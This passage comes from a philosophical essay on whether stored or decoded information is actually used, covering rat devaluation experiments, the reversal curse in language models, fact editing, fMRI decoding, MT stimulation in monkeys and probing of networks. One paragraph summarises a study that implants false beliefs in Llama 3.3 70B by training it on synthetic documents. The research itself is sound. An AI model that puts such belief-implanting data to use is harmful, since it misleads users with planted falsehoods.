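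These tests are stronger together, because a shortcut that passes one will often fail another. Block's full table would pass them all.

### Rats and devalued food

The psychologists Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson changed rats' goal to find out what the animals learn when they press a lever for food. According to an older theory, a reward only strengthens the link between seeing the lever and pressing it. The rat would then have something like a one-line table, "lever: press", which contains no information about the food.

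*Instrumental responding following reinforcer devaluation* (1981) describes an experiment using two kinds of pellet, one sugar and the other a mixed food. Hungry rats could earn one kind by pressing a lever, and they received the other kind whether or not they pressed. The experimenters then removed the lever, gave the rats one of the two kinds, and followed it with injections of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. Some rats were given the food they had earned, and others the free food. Finally, the experimenters returned the lever, but pressing it produced nothing.

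The rats that had learned to dislike the food they had earned pressed less than those that had learned to dislike the free food. No pellets arrived during the test, so the rats could not have learned then that pressing led to food they disliked. Illness alone can't explain the difference, because both groups had been ill. The rats seem to have learned separately that pressing produces a certain food and that this food is now bad, and then combined the two.

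A link between the lever and pressing would not produce this result. But the result could arise if the rats avoided the lever because it reminded them of the food. Dickinson and colleagues addressed this possibility in 1996 with a single pole that rats could push left for one food or right for another. When one food became less attractive, the rats made fewer pushes in the direction that had produced it. Avoidance of the pole could not explain this, because both actions used the same pole.

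Rats do not always use what they know about the food. Adams reported in 1982 that devaluing the food reduced pressing in rats that had earned 100 rewards but not in rats that had earned 500, whose pressing had become a habit. Coutureau and Killcross (2003) temporarily inactivated the infralimbic cortex, a small area in the front of the brain, in rats with long training, and devaluation reduced their pressing again. These rats had apparently kept their knowledge of what pressing produces, even though it did not guide their habit. So failing a behavioural test does not show that the information is missing, or that the animal could never use it.

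### The reversal curse

Researchers have run similar tests on language models, neural networks trained on large amounts of text, usually to predict the next word. Training stores information in the network's *weights*, the adjustable strengths of its connections.

In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned models on invented facts, such as that Daphne Barrington directed *A Journey Through Time*. When the name had always come first in training, the models could often say what the person had done, but when given the description, they produced the right name almost 0% of the time. Similarly, GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity when given the parent only 33% of the time.

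The phrase "A is B" can make the failure sound stranger or more general than it is. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping two names doesn't always preserve the meaning. The reverse of "Ann is Bob's mother" is "Bob is Ann's child", not "Bob is Ann's mother". A proper test therefore has to use the inverse relation.

The failure also doesn't show that the models lack an understanding of inverse relations. Berglund and colleagues found that models could reverse a fact when it appeared in the prompt. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) reports controlled experiments in which the failure came mainly from word order in the training text and largely disappeared when that text contained both orders. People have similar gaps, like the one in Jack's memory of his neighbour's apartment.

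A February 2026 survey, *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, still lists the reversal curse, but it is much milder for well-known kinds of facts in the strongest models tested since then. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as *encoded* if a model could supply it when given the original text up to that point, and as *known* only if the model could also answer four questions about it, two in each direction. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both released in 2025, encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not directly recall roughly a quarter to a third of them.

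GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had encoded when asked in the original direction and 74% when asked in reverse. The 9-point gap shrank to 2 points when it could work through intermediate steps before answering. Reverse questions were also no harder than direct ones when the models only had to choose from a list. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have usually stored the association but have trouble retrieving it.

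This is a plausible explanation, but it doesn't overturn the earlier experiment. Facts on Wikipedia often appear elsewhere in both directions, so a model may have learned the two answers separately. *The Reversal Curse* could rule this out because it used invented facts. Even a perfect score would show only that a model could retrieve a fact in response to more kinds of question.

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, examined whether better answers to reversed questions come from one stored fact or two. They trained models on invented facts and, for some models, hid parts of each statement so that the model had to fill them in. On facts about fictional celebrities, ordinary training left accuracy on reversed questions near zero. Training with hidden words raised it to 45.0% in Gemma 3 4B and 86.4% in BERT-Large, but it fell to 0% if the researchers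 never hid the name that the reversed question asked for.

So the models learned to answer in reverse only when training had made them predict that name from the rest of the statement. Coda-Forno and colleagues also compared the models' internal states and found that those for the two directions were far apart, as if each direction had its own entry. They allow that a more complex link between the two might exist. If there are two entries, the behavioural test has only led engineers to build a table with more entries. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, report that a different change to the training data raised a one-billion-weight model's score on reversed facts from near zero to 50%. This shows that ordinary next-word models can reverse facts, though the score alone doesn't show how they do it.

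### From storing facts to working with them

Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li separated storage from other abilities in a series called *Physics of Language Models*. In a 2023 paper on storage and extraction, they invented biographies for 100,000 people, including details such as birth date, university and employer, and trained small models on them from scratch. They then trained the models to answer questions about half of the people and tested the models on the other half.

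When each person had only one biography, the models could reproduce the text but answered only about a tenth of the new questions correctly. They answered well over nine in ten correctly when each person had several biographies that differed in wording and sentence order. With a single biography, the models seem to have linked each detail to the words before it, so they could continue the passage but couldn't recall the detail from the person's name.

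Their companion paper on *manipulation* tested something closer to use. A typical question was whether a person had been born in an even-numbered month. Models that could state the birth date still had great difficulty answering unless they first wrote out the month. Training them to write it out didn't help much when they later had to answer without doing so. The models also failed almost completely when they had to identify a person from their details.

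These results suggest that retrieval can be a step towards use. Once the month is written out, the model can work with it as it does with any other text. The traveller does something similar if she has to repeat her foreign phrase under her breath before she understands it. If we count the model and its written notes as one system, that system uses the stored date, but the processing that produces an immediate answer does not.

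Calderon and colleagues' results fit this picture. Models designed to reason before they answer used intermediate steps to recover 40–65% of the encoded facts they could not recall directly, but at most about a fifth of the facts they had not encoded. The steps therefore seem to have helped mainly with finding what was already stored. But each question concerned a single fact, so the study updates Allen-Zhu and Li's work on extraction more than their work on manipulation.

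### Does an edited fact change its consequences?

Researchers can also change a fact inside a model and test whether the revision spreads. In 2022, Meng and colleagues altered a small part of a network's weights so that it would place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. If the model uses this as a fact about the tower, its directions to the tower from Paris should change too.

In an early test of 5,000 edits, *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen and colleagues, 2023) found that editing methods often left related answers unchanged. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better. *MQuAKE* (Zhong and colleagues, 2023) reported similar failures on questions that required more than one step. For instance, after an edit to who is prime minister of the United Kingdom, a model might name the new prime minister but still give the old one's spouse, apparently without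 using its new answer to the first question to answer the second.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, repeated such tests with a newer model, Llama 3.3 70B, and 24 false claims. One claim was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F rather than 350°F. The researchers compared three ways of implanting each claim: putting it in a prompt, editing the model's weights directly, and training the model on 40,000 artificial documents that treated the claim as true, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages. They then gave the model tasks in which the claim mattered but did not appear, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget.

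Direct editing again performed poorly. Both the prompt and the documents usually led the model to apply the claim in these tasks, except when it was blatantly false. When researchers challenged the model in a debate, it often gave up the claim if it had only the prompt, but usually defended it if it had been trained on the documents. This difference bears more on whether the model believed the claim than on whether it used it, since a person can use an assumption throughout a calculation and drop it as soon as someone objects.

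Slocum and colleagues have therefore shown that implanting a fact can change a model's answers about its consequences, though this doesn't overturn the evidence against direct editing. Their method also makes it hard to rule out that the model only stored a richer table of answers. The researchers wrote the documents from a detailed description of a world in which the claim was true, including some of its implications, so a model might have learned several of the tested consequences from the documents instead of working them out. More distant consequences are better evidence that the model used the claim. For example, a model that had learned that gravity follows an inverse cube law also changed its estimates of how likely astronomers were to find planets around other stars.

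The same claim about gravity shows that revision can spread to some tasks and not others. The model used the false law to solve physics problems but could identify the law as false when asked to find mistakes in a passage that stated it. Elga and Rayo could describe this with an access table that has different laws of gravity in different rows.

### Can a lookup table explain what language models do?

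Cameron Yetman argues in *Representation in large language models* that lookup tables alone cannot explain everything language models do. A multiplication table that goes up to 12 × 12 does not contain the answer to 13 × 12. Yetman concludes that if a model gives good answers well outside its training examples, it is probably not just looking up those answers.

One of his cases is Othello-GPT, a network that Li and colleagues (2023) trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Its training data included neither the rules nor a description of the board, but at its best its moves were legal 99.99% of the time. The researchers then trained it again without a quarter of the game's possible lines of play and tested it on games that included them. Its moves were still legal 99.98% of the time, although a table of its training games would have had no entry for many of the positions.

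Patel and Pavlick (2022) gave a language model 60 examples that paired colour codes with colour names, all from one part of the spectrum, then asked it to name colours from another part. The right name was among its three most probable answers 34% of the time. To check whether the model was remembering pairs from its training, they shifted all the names systematically, which changed every pair but kept the relations between the colours. The model scored 36% with the shifted names, compared with 13% when the pairing was random. These scores are low, but memorised pairs can't explain why the model did as well with the shifted names.

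Defenders of the lookup view can reply that a table need not require an exact match, since a *fuzzy* table groups similar inputs together. Yetman's example is a translation program that has learned the French for "kitten" but has never been given "kitty". Because the two words share several pairs of letters, the program gives the same translation, *chaton*. Yetman answers that such a program is comparing the new word with stored representations of spelling, so the fuzzy table is just one way representations might work.

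This reply seems right about spelling, since the program uses information about which letters occur together. But the program would translate "kitten heel", a kind of shoe, as if it involved a young cat, and nothing in the example suggests that it uses any information about cats. It is much like the traveller when she used her trace only as a record of sounds. Yetman leaves open whether language models represent the wider world or only features of text, so his argument shows that they probably use some information, but not what that information is about.

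Yetman also does not think that flexible behaviour proves that a system has representations. Othello-GPT might keep track of the whole board, or it might rely on many local rules about which moves tend to be legal after which others. Either could produce nearly perfect play on the test games. To decide between them, he recommends using probes to read variables from the network's internal states, then changing those states to see whether its moves change accordingly.

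## Does information decoded from a brain show what the brain uses?

Neuroscientists read variables from brains much as Yetman recommends for Othello-GPT. They train a decoder to predict what someone is seeing, hearing or remembering from her brain activity. The decoder's success doesn't by itself show that her brain uses the same information.

In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) explain the method with an imaginary experiment. A volunteer lies in a functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scanner, which records changes in blood oxygen, an indirect sign of neural activity. She looks many times at each of two striped patterns, say one tilted left and one tilted right. The scanner divides her brain into small blocks called *voxels* and measures a response from each. The researchers then choose a region to analyse, such as part of the primary visual cortex (V1), where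 the cortex begins to process signals from the eyes.

If the region has N voxels, each viewing of a pattern gives the researchers N numbers, x<sub>1</sub> to x<sub>N</sub>. A *linear* decoder multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and answers "left" if the total exceeds a threshold c:

w<sub>1</sub>x<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>x<sub>2</sub> + … + w<sub>N</sub>x<sub>N</sub> > c

A computer finds the weights and threshold that best separate the two patterns in one part of the data, and the researchers test the decoder on the rest. Testing it on the same data would prove little, because with enough voxels some set of weights would fit by luck. The researchers use each part of the data in turn as the test set and average the scores. Guessing would be right half the time, so an average reliably above 50% shows that activity in the region carries information about the tilt.

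### The decoder's dictum

Many neuroscientists then draw a further conclusion, which Ritchie and colleagues call the *decoder's dictum*. According to the dictum, if researchers can decode information from patterns of neural activity, that is strong evidence about what those patterns represent. Ritchie and colleagues find it in both experimental papers and reviews, and they reconstruct the reasoning behind it roughly as follows:

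1. Successful decoding shows that neural activity carries information about what the person is seeing.
2. If the activity represents something, the brain must be able to decode it, so there must be some way to decode it.
3. A representation is a state that carries information in a format the system can use.
4. Linear decoders resemble the way the brain reads its own signals, so whatever they can read is in a usable format.

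The second step is only that what the brain represents can be decoded. To infer from decoding that the brain represents something, the argument needs the fourth step, which Ritchie and colleagues attack. They accept, at least for the sake of argument, that information fixes content. But they object that researchers rarely know which information a decoder relies on, and so can't assume that the brain relies on it too.

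The tilt of a striped pattern is a good test case because neuroscientists already know a lot about how V1 encodes it. Cells that prefer similar tilts cluster together in columns. In humans these columns are about 2 mm across, but a typical voxel is more than 2 mm wide in every direction, so it should mix cells with different preferences. *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?* (de-Wit, Alexander and colleagues, 2016) cites an estimate that a voxel 3 mm across contains about 40,000 neurons. Decoders can still tell the tilts apart, even though one might expect such a voxel to respond equally to all of them.

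There are several competing explanations for how a decoder can identify a striped pattern's tilt from activity in V1. Some voxels may happen to include slightly more cells that prefer one tilt. V1 may also favour different tilts in different parts of its map of the visual field, or the decoder may respond to activity caused by the pattern's edges. So even though researchers know that the brain represents tilt, they don't know whether the decoder uses the same signals as the brain.

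Motion is an even more awkward case for the dictum. Most cells in MT, or V5, respond selectively to the direction of motion, compared with fewer than half in V1. But Ritchie and colleagues report that when Seymour and colleagues (2009) decoded motion from fMRI, their accuracy was 86% in V1 and only 65% in MT. Wang and colleagues (2014) found a bias in how early visual areas respond to different directions, which was absent from MT and appears to explain the difference. Researchers relying on decoding alone would have wrongly concluded that V1 is more specialized for motion than MT.

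Failure to decode is also poor evidence that information is absent. Dubois and colleagues (2015) studied areas of the monkey brain that respond to faces. Individual neurons in the areas nearest the front distinguished one face from another, but decoders trained on fMRI data from those areas could not. A likely reason is that neurons that responded most to different faces were evenly mixed, so each voxel responded in much the same way to every face.

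Ritchie and colleagues conclude that the dictum is false. Since it is a claim about the strength of evidence, a few counterexamples might not seem enough to refute it. What matters is how often decoding succeeds in regions that do not use the information. Suppose it succeeds in 90% of the regions that use a certain kind of information and in 80% of those that don't. Someone who thought it 50% likely that a region used the information should then raise her estimate after a success only to

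0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 53%

Nobody knows the real percentages, but decoders do seem to be good at finding information whether or not the brain uses it.

### Why use linear decoders?

Neuroscientists prefer linear decoders partly because they are easy to train and partly because a neuron might work in a similar way. It receives signals through connections of different strengths, adds them up, and fires if the total is high enough. If a linear decoder can read a variable from a population of neurons, then perhaps a single neuron that receives signals from that population could read it too.

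More flexible decoders can find information that no single step of this kind could extract. Suppose two cells are either both active or both silent when an apple is in view, and exactly one is active when a pear is. No choice of weights and threshold separates the apples from the pears, but a nonlinear decoder can check whether the two cells are in the same state. A powerful enough decoder could decode almost anything a region carries information about, so researchers don't treat its success as evidence of what the region represents.

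The trouble, Ritchie and colleagues argue, is that linear decoders are also greedy, because they can combine a great many weak signals. Suppose each voxel's average response differs between the two tilts by only a fifth of the standard deviation of its noise. If the noise is normally distributed and independent from voxel to voxel, the best linear decoder is right with probability

Φ(0.1 × √N)

where Φ(z) is the proportion of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations above the mean. With one voxel the decoder is right about 54% of the time, hardly better than guessing. With 100 voxels it is right about 84% of the time.

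A neuron may not receive signals from all those voxels. As de-Wit and colleagues point out, cells in V2, the next visual area, receive signals from only a small part of V1, whereas fMRI decoders often combine signals from all of it. In the example above, a cell that received signals from only four voxels' worth of V1 would be right about 58% of the time, even with the best possible weights. Some later areas sample more widely, but that doesn't show that they combine the signals as the decoder does.

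Baker and colleagues add that the assumption of linear decoding can be too strict, since single neurons can perform some nonlinear operations. A linear decoder is therefore a rough test of whether information is usable, the second of their three levels. It can miss information the brain could use or pick up information it couldn't.

The location of activity in V1, for example, may be more useful to an observer than to the brain. Neighbouring points in the visual field activate neighbouring parts of V1, so a researcher can tell where an object is from where the activity is. But de-Wit and colleagues ask how the fact that two V1 cells lie side by side could influence neurons elsewhere. Researchers can reconstruct a map in V1 of the patient D.F., who could post a card through a slot but not describe the slot's angle, yet she is severely impaired at judging where objects are in relation to one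 another. Another patient, A.G., cannot see in much of the visual field but has a largely normal map.

### Does the pattern weaken when people make mistakes?

Researchers can strengthen the case that the brain uses decoded information by comparing that information with people's behavior. Williams, Dang and Kanwisher (2007), in *Only some spatial patterns of fMRI response are read out*, scanned people who were trying to tell shapes apart. The researchers could decode each shape's category both from early visual areas that map the visual field and from the lateral occipital cortex (LOC), a later area. If people based their answers on one of these patterns, that pattern should have been weaker when they answered wrongly.

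Williams and colleagues found such a difference only in the LOC. They concluded that the brain reads out the LOC pattern during the task but not the pattern in the early areas. This is better evidence of use than decoding alone, because it shows that equally decodable patterns can relate differently to behaviour.

However, the early areas supply much of the information that later areas use to recognise shapes. If a mistake arises after the early areas have passed on their signals, the early pattern will be as strong as on a correct trial, even though later areas used it both times. The LOC result also has another possible explanation. A lapse in attention might both weaken the pattern in someone's LOC and lead her to answer wrongly, without the weaker pattern causing the wrong answer.

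Decoded information may match behaviour closely even if the brain does not use it. In 2006, Philiastides and Sajda trained decoders on electrical activity recorded from the scalp and found no significant difference between the decoders' performance and people's. Haynes and Rees could tell from activity in V1 whether people were perceiving a visual illusion. But Ritchie and colleagues observe that a region may carry information that reliably correlates with what the brain uses, even though the brain does not use it in that form. In Pohl and colleagues' imaginary example, a brain area picks up its neighbour's response to ripe apples, so its activity would predict people's choices well.

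Ritchie and colleagues suggest looking for a more detailed match, based on a psychological model of how people make the judgement. If people classify an object by comparing the evidence with a boundary, they should answer faster when the evidence is further from it. In the linear decoder above, the corresponding distance depends on how far the weighted total is from c. Carlson and Ritchie tested this prediction in two studies, using fMRI and magnetic recordings, and found that people responded faster when the brain's pattern was further from the decoder's boundary.

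Ritchie and colleagues think such results make it implausible that the information is in the wrong format, though they don't claim that the results prove representation. Even this weaker claim seems a little strong. If the area next to the one that responds to ripe apples copied its neighbour's activity closely enough, it would copy the distances too. Its activity would then predict both what people decide and how quickly, even though it contributed nothing to the decision.

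### Stimulating area MT

Researchers can test whether activity in a brain area contributes to a decision by changing that activity. *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception* (Newsome, Britten and colleagues, 1990) describes a series of experiments on area MT in rhesus monkeys. The monkeys watched a patch of flickering dots for one or two seconds. Some of the dots moved together in one of two opposite directions, while the rest appeared at random places. The monkeys then looked at one of two lights to report the direction and received a drink if they were right. The researchers varied the task's difficulty by changing the percentage of dots that moved together, and defined a monkey's threshold as the percentage at which it answered correctly 82% of the time.

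First, they injected a toxin to damage a small part of MT, usually 2 to 3 square millimetres. The next day, one monkey needed three to eight times as many dots moving together to reach its threshold. It performed normally when the dots appeared on the other side of its visual field, which the undamaged half of the brain handles. It could also still judge the orientation of faint stripes on the affected side, so the injection had not simply made it blind or inattentive there.

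The researchers also recorded single MT neurons while the monkeys did the task. To compare a neuron with a monkey, they imagined an observer who had access to that neuron and to an otherwise identical "antineuron" that preferred the opposite direction. The observer chose whichever direction produced the larger response, and so was right with probability

P(correct) = P(response to preferred direction > response to opposite direction)

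For one neuron, this imaginary observer reached the 82% threshold when 4.4% of the dots moved together, while the monkey needed 6.1%. So the neuron carried enough information to do the task slightly better than the monkey did. But this is still a kind of decoding, and it doesn't show that the monkey used that neuron.

The most direct evidence came from electrical stimulation. MT suits this experiment because neurons that prefer the same direction lie close together, so a weak current affects many of them at once. The researchers lowered an electrode into MT, found which direction the nearby neurons preferred, and placed the dots where those neurons would respond to them. On half of the trials, they passed 10-microamp pulses through the electrode at 200 per second for as long as the dots were visible.

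*Playing the electric light orchestra* (2015) recounts that Salzman and colleagues had designed the method to measure how artificial activity combines with what the animal sees. The current made the monkeys more likely to report the direction that the stimulated neurons preferred. One can think of this effect as equivalent to adding dots that move in that direction. Suppose a monkey reports upward motion on 50% of trials when all the dots move randomly, and on 70% when the current is also on. If moving 8% of the dots upward without the current would produce the same increase, the current has the same effect as 8% of the dots moving upward.

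This is much stronger evidence of use than the damage is. An injury could make a monkey worse at judging motion in many ways, but the current pushed judgements toward the direction that the researchers had predicted from the information the neurons carry. That is hard to explain unless something downstream uses activity in those neurons as a sign of motion in that direction.

Ditterich, Mazurek and Shadlen (2003) later studied how the signals affect the decision by letting monkeys answer whenever they were ready. Stimulation sped up decisions in favour of the neurons' preferred direction and slowed decisions against it. This suggests that the current added to the evidence the monkey was weighing, and did not just trigger an eye movement.

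*Linking neural population formatting to function* (2025) compared MT with the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain. When researchers stimulated MT, monkeys tended to report a direction between that of the dots and the one the stimulated neurons preferred. If the dots moved up and the neurons preferred right, the answer might be up and to the right. When researchers stimulated the prefrontal area, the monkeys sometimes reported one direction and sometimes the other. Both areas affected the choice, but the rest of the brain seems to have combined their signals with the visual evidence in different ways.

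### Which content did the monkey use?

A neuron can carry information about several things, and even a successful intervention may not show which of them matters to the animal. Many MT neurons respond to depth as well as direction of motion. *Perceptual "Read-Out" of Conjoined Direction and Disparity Maps in Extrastriate Area MT* (2004) reports that the effect of electrical stimulation on three monkeys' judgements of direction, tested at 102 sites, depended on how strongly the neurons at each site were tuned to depth. So we can't assume that the current acts simply as a signal of "motion to the right".

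*A Causal Role for V5/MT Neurons Coding Motion-Disparity Conjunctions* (2013) uses a display of a transparent rotating cylinder made of two sheets of dots, one moving left and the other right. Which way the cylinder seems to turn depends on which sheet looks nearer. Electrical current applied to V5/MT would favour one rotation if it signalled "near and moving right", but not if it signalled only "near" or only "moving right", because both rotations include a near sheet and a sheet moving right. The study concludes that neurons coding such combinations of depth and motion play a causal role in determining which way the cylinder seems to turn.

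Experiments like this can rule out one content in favour of another only when the two predict different behaviour. Making a frog snap with an electrode, for example, would not show whether it had represented a fly or a small, dark, moving thing, since both descriptions predict the same behaviour.

Stimulation also creates activity that may never occur naturally. Like the light that reactivated silent engrams in mice, the current shows what activity in certain cells can do, but not whether similar activity normally contributes to the task. In MT, the recordings and the effects of damage help to show that it does.

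### What damage can and cannot show

Damage to a brain area raises the opposite problem, because it may disrupt behaviour without removing any information the behaviour depends on. Pulling out a radio's power cable stops the music, even though the cable doesn't carry the tune. Newsome and colleagues considered a similar explanation of their first result, that MT might only provide a steady, nonspecific drive to some other area that held the information about direction. They thought this view was extreme but possible, so they went on to record from MT and stimulate it.

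Damage also affects every feature of a region's activity at once, including how fast its neurons fire, when they fire and which of them fire together, so it can't show which feature carries the information. De-Wit and colleagues recommend more selective interventions, such as the magnetic pulses that Romei and colleagues applied to one area of people's brains at different frequencies. Higher-frequency pulses made people process the details of an image more, while lower-frequency pulses favoured its overall shape. This suggests that the timing of activity matters to how the brain uses it.

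An area's contribution can also go unnoticed because another area can do the same job. If either of two areas could supply the direction of motion on its own, silencing only one would leave the monkey's performance unchanged. A researcher who silenced them one at a time might conclude that the monkey used neither.

Something like this may have happened as the monkeys recovered. With daily practice, the monkey with the small injury returned to normal within a week. Another monkey, which had lost all of MT on one side, never fully recovered, but its lasting impairment was smaller than the one it had in the first week. Newsome and colleagues inferred that pathways outside MT were responsible for some of the recovery. Testing the first monkey only after a week would have shown no sign that the damaged tissue had ever mattered. The recovery also does not show that the other pathways contributed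 before the injury, since they might have begun to do so only afterwards.

Some uses have no immediate effect on behaviour. Baker and colleagues give the example of working memory, which may hold information that turns out not to be needed. To detect this kind of use, researchers have to look for effects on other parts of the brain.

### A test with spoken words

Sorensen, Avcu and colleagues (2024), in *Neural representation of phonological wordform in temporal cortex*, tried to find such effects in people. They wanted to know where the brain represents the sound pattern of a whole word, rather than its individual sounds or its meaning. They said that activity counts as a representation only if it distinguishes one word from another, influences later processing and occurs in a plausible part of the brain, so they accepted that decoding alone would not be enough.

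Twenty people listened to short words and invented words and pressed a key to say which were real, while researchers recorded the magnetic and electrical activity of their brains. The researchers then trained decoders on the recordings for some words and tested them on other words that sounded similar. For example, they might train a decoder to distinguish words like "pick" from words like "tote", then test it on "pig" and "toad". Since "pick" and "pig" sound alike but mean different things, success would suggest that the decoder was using sound and not meaning.

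Sorensen and colleagues examined 39 brain regions, and five supported this kind of decoding when the training items were real words. When the training items were invented words, such as "pid" and "tobe", only one did, and only before the sound had ended. This suggests that the later activity reflected words people had stored in memory, not just shared consonants and vowels.

To test for an influence on later processing, the researchers used *Granger causality*. One signal Granger-causes another if its past improves predictions of the other's future beyond what the rest of the available data predicts. They tested whether activity in one of the five regions helped to predict how well they could decode words from another region moments later. Between 250 and 550 milliseconds after a word began, they found 13 of the 20 possible influences. Many involved a region in the right middle temporal gyrus,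 which earlier research had linked to recognising words.

This comes closer to showing use than most decoding studies do, but Granger causality only tests whether activity in one region helps predict activity in another, without intervening on either. Suppose a third area sends the same signal to two regions, and it reaches one after 20 milliseconds and the other after 50. Activity in the first region will then help predict activity in the second, although nothing passes between them. Sorensen and colleagues reduced this risk by including all 39 regions in their model, but they could not rule out a source they had not measured. Baker and colleagues warn that such methods can be unreliable because the timing of brain activity is so complex.

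The task also limits what the experiment can show about use. People only had to say whether they had heard a real word, so their answers did not show whether they had heard "pig" or "toad". It would be better evidence if disturbing the region in the right middle temporal gyrus made people mistake one word for another that sounded like it, much as the monkeys mistook one direction of motion for another.

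## How can use be tested inside an artificial neural network?

An artificial neural network processes its input in a series of *layers*, and the units in each layer take numerical values called *activations*. An investigator can record every activation, change any of them and run the network again on exactly the same input. By contrast, a current passed through a monkey's area MT affects many neurons at once, and nobody knows exactly what those neurons would have done without it. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, add that a language model normally begins each conversation in the same state, so nothing carries over from the last trial.

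Engineers can list every number in a neural network and every step of its arithmetic and still not know whether an activation represents a noun, a ferry or something else. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) recalls a similar problem that the philosopher David Lewis set in 1974, which is to work out what a man called Karl believes, wants and means from complete knowledge of him as a physical system.

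### Turning criteria into measurements

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for representation and a way to measure each. In one example, the language model BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it mistook "waltzes" for a verb. To test this, Harding divides the network at some layer. The layers up to that point produce a set of activations, and the remaining layers, the *downstream system*, turn them into an answer. The division resembles Millikan's distinction between producer and consumer, although Harding wants her method to suit other theories too.

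Her *information* criterion requires the activations to carry information about a property, in this case each word's part of speech. The test is to train a probe to predict the property from the activations. The probe's average loss, measured in log-probability, can't be lower than the uncertainty that remains once the activations are known, so a successful probe sets a minimum for the mutual information:

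I(property; activations) ≥ H(property) − average loss of the probe

If four parts of speech were equally common, there would be 2 bits of uncertainty about a word's part of speech before the probe used the activations. If the probe's average loss were 0.5 bits, the activations would carry at least 1.5 bits of information about the part of speech.

The *use* criterion requires the network to use information about part of speech for its task. To test this, the investigator alters the activations so that probes predict the part of speech with less certainty but their other predictions stay the same. If BERT's judgements then get worse, it was using the information. Nobody knows which probe most resembles the downstream system, so Harding requires the alteration to work on every plausible candidate.

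The *misrepresentation* criterion requires that the activations can be wrong about the property. To test this in BERT, the investigator changes the activations until the probes classify "waltzes" as a noun. If BERT then becomes more likely to accept the sentence, its earlier mistake was a misrepresentation. This test corrects a single suspected error and checks whether the behaviour improves, which is more than researchers can easily do with a frog.

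Harding's criteria specify when a network represents a property *for a particular task*. Cameron Yetman objects in *Representation in large language models* that this explains too little. A map of Toronto in someone's head should help explain how he gets between any two points in the city, not only how he gets from Union Station to the Eaton Centre. Yetman also rejects the misrepresentation criterion, because errors in a representation don't explain failure on their own. A driver who never leaves the highways does as well with a map that shows only the highways correctly as with a perfect one, and a driver who holds an accurate map the wrong way round will reliably get lost.

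The first objection seems right about what a representation is, but an experiment on one task can support only a claim about that task. Researchers can support a broader claim by altering the same state and checking the effect on several tasks. They might find that the information is available for some tasks and not for others, much as in one of Elga and Rayo's access tables. The second objection is weaker. The lost driver example shows that accuracy doesn't guarantee success, but it doesn't show that something incapable of being wrong could be a representation.

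### What can a probe show?

A probe decodes information from a network, but its success doesn't show that the network uses that information, just as decoding information from a brain doesn't show that the brain uses it. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) connects probes with informational theories of content, on which representing something is a matter of carrying information about it. A successful probe is direct evidence of representation on those theories, but only a first step toward showing representation on a use-based theory.

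A probe can mislead even as a test of whether information is in a usable format, because a powerful probe, like a powerful decoder of brain activity, may itself do the processing needed to make the information usable. Yetman compares this to a scavenger hunt. I may not be able to follow clues that somebody else can, but if a child can follow them, I surely can too. Researchers therefore prefer small, simple probes. A simple probe's failure shows much less than its success, since I may be able to follow clues that defeat the child.

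Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a check called a *control task*. They gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "ferry" might always be labelled an adverb. A probe can learn such labels only by memorising them. If it does nearly as well on the random labels as on the real ones, it may have memorised the real ones too.

A probe for part of speech can also succeed by recognising the word. "The" is almost always an article, so a probe that identifies the word can label it correctly. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, therefore measured only what the activations add to a baseline, such as a fixed code for each word that ignores its context. With this control, they found that properties such as part of speech were accessible at deeper layers than researchers had thought.

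Their method extends Xu and colleagues' measure of usable information, which is how much the best average loss within a given family of decoders falls when the decoders are given the state. For linear decoders, this drop can be zero even when the state determines the answer. For example, two units in a network, *a* and *b*, could work like the two brain cells that match for an apple and differ for a pear. Each unit can be 0 or 1, and all four combinations are equally likely. Without the units, the best prediction gives each fruit a probability of one half, for a loss of 1 bit. The two units together determine the fruit, so their mutual information with it is also 1 bit.

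A linear decoder of the usual kind calculates the logarithm of the odds that the fruit is a pear as a weighted sum:

L(a, b) = w<sub>1</sub>a + w<sub>2</sub>b + c

Whatever the weights,

L(0, 0) + L(1, 1) = L(0, 1) + L(1, 0)

The left side covers the two apple cases and the right side the two pear cases. The decoder therefore can't become more confident of "pear" for the pears, taken together, without becoming equally more confident of "pear" for the apples. Its best policy is to ignore the units and say 50% every time:

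I<sub>linear</sub> = 1 − 1 = 0 bits

If the decoder can also use the product *ab*, it can calculate w(a + b − 2ab − ½), which is positive for every pear and negative for every apple. As w grows, the loss approaches zero and the usable information approaches the full 1 bit.

The result also depends on how we score the decoder. A linear rule that only has to name the fruit can reach 75% accuracy by outputting "pear" unless both units are 0. That is well above chance, even though the state has no usable information by the other measure. Investigators need to fix both the family of decoders and the score before the experiment, or almost any result could count as success.

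### Editing a game of Othello

Othello-GPT almost always makes legal moves, but this does not settle whether it keeps track of the board. Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the network's activations, and only nonlinear probes succeeded. When Nanda and colleagues (2023) relabelled the discs as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move, a linear probe could also classify the squares.

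The example of the apples and pears helps explain the difference. A disc is black if it is mine and black is to move, or if it is yours and white is to move. So even if the network records both whose disc it is and whose turn it is in a simple form, a linear decoder can't combine them to get the colour. The first probes were designed to read the right information, but in a format that the network apparently doesn't use.

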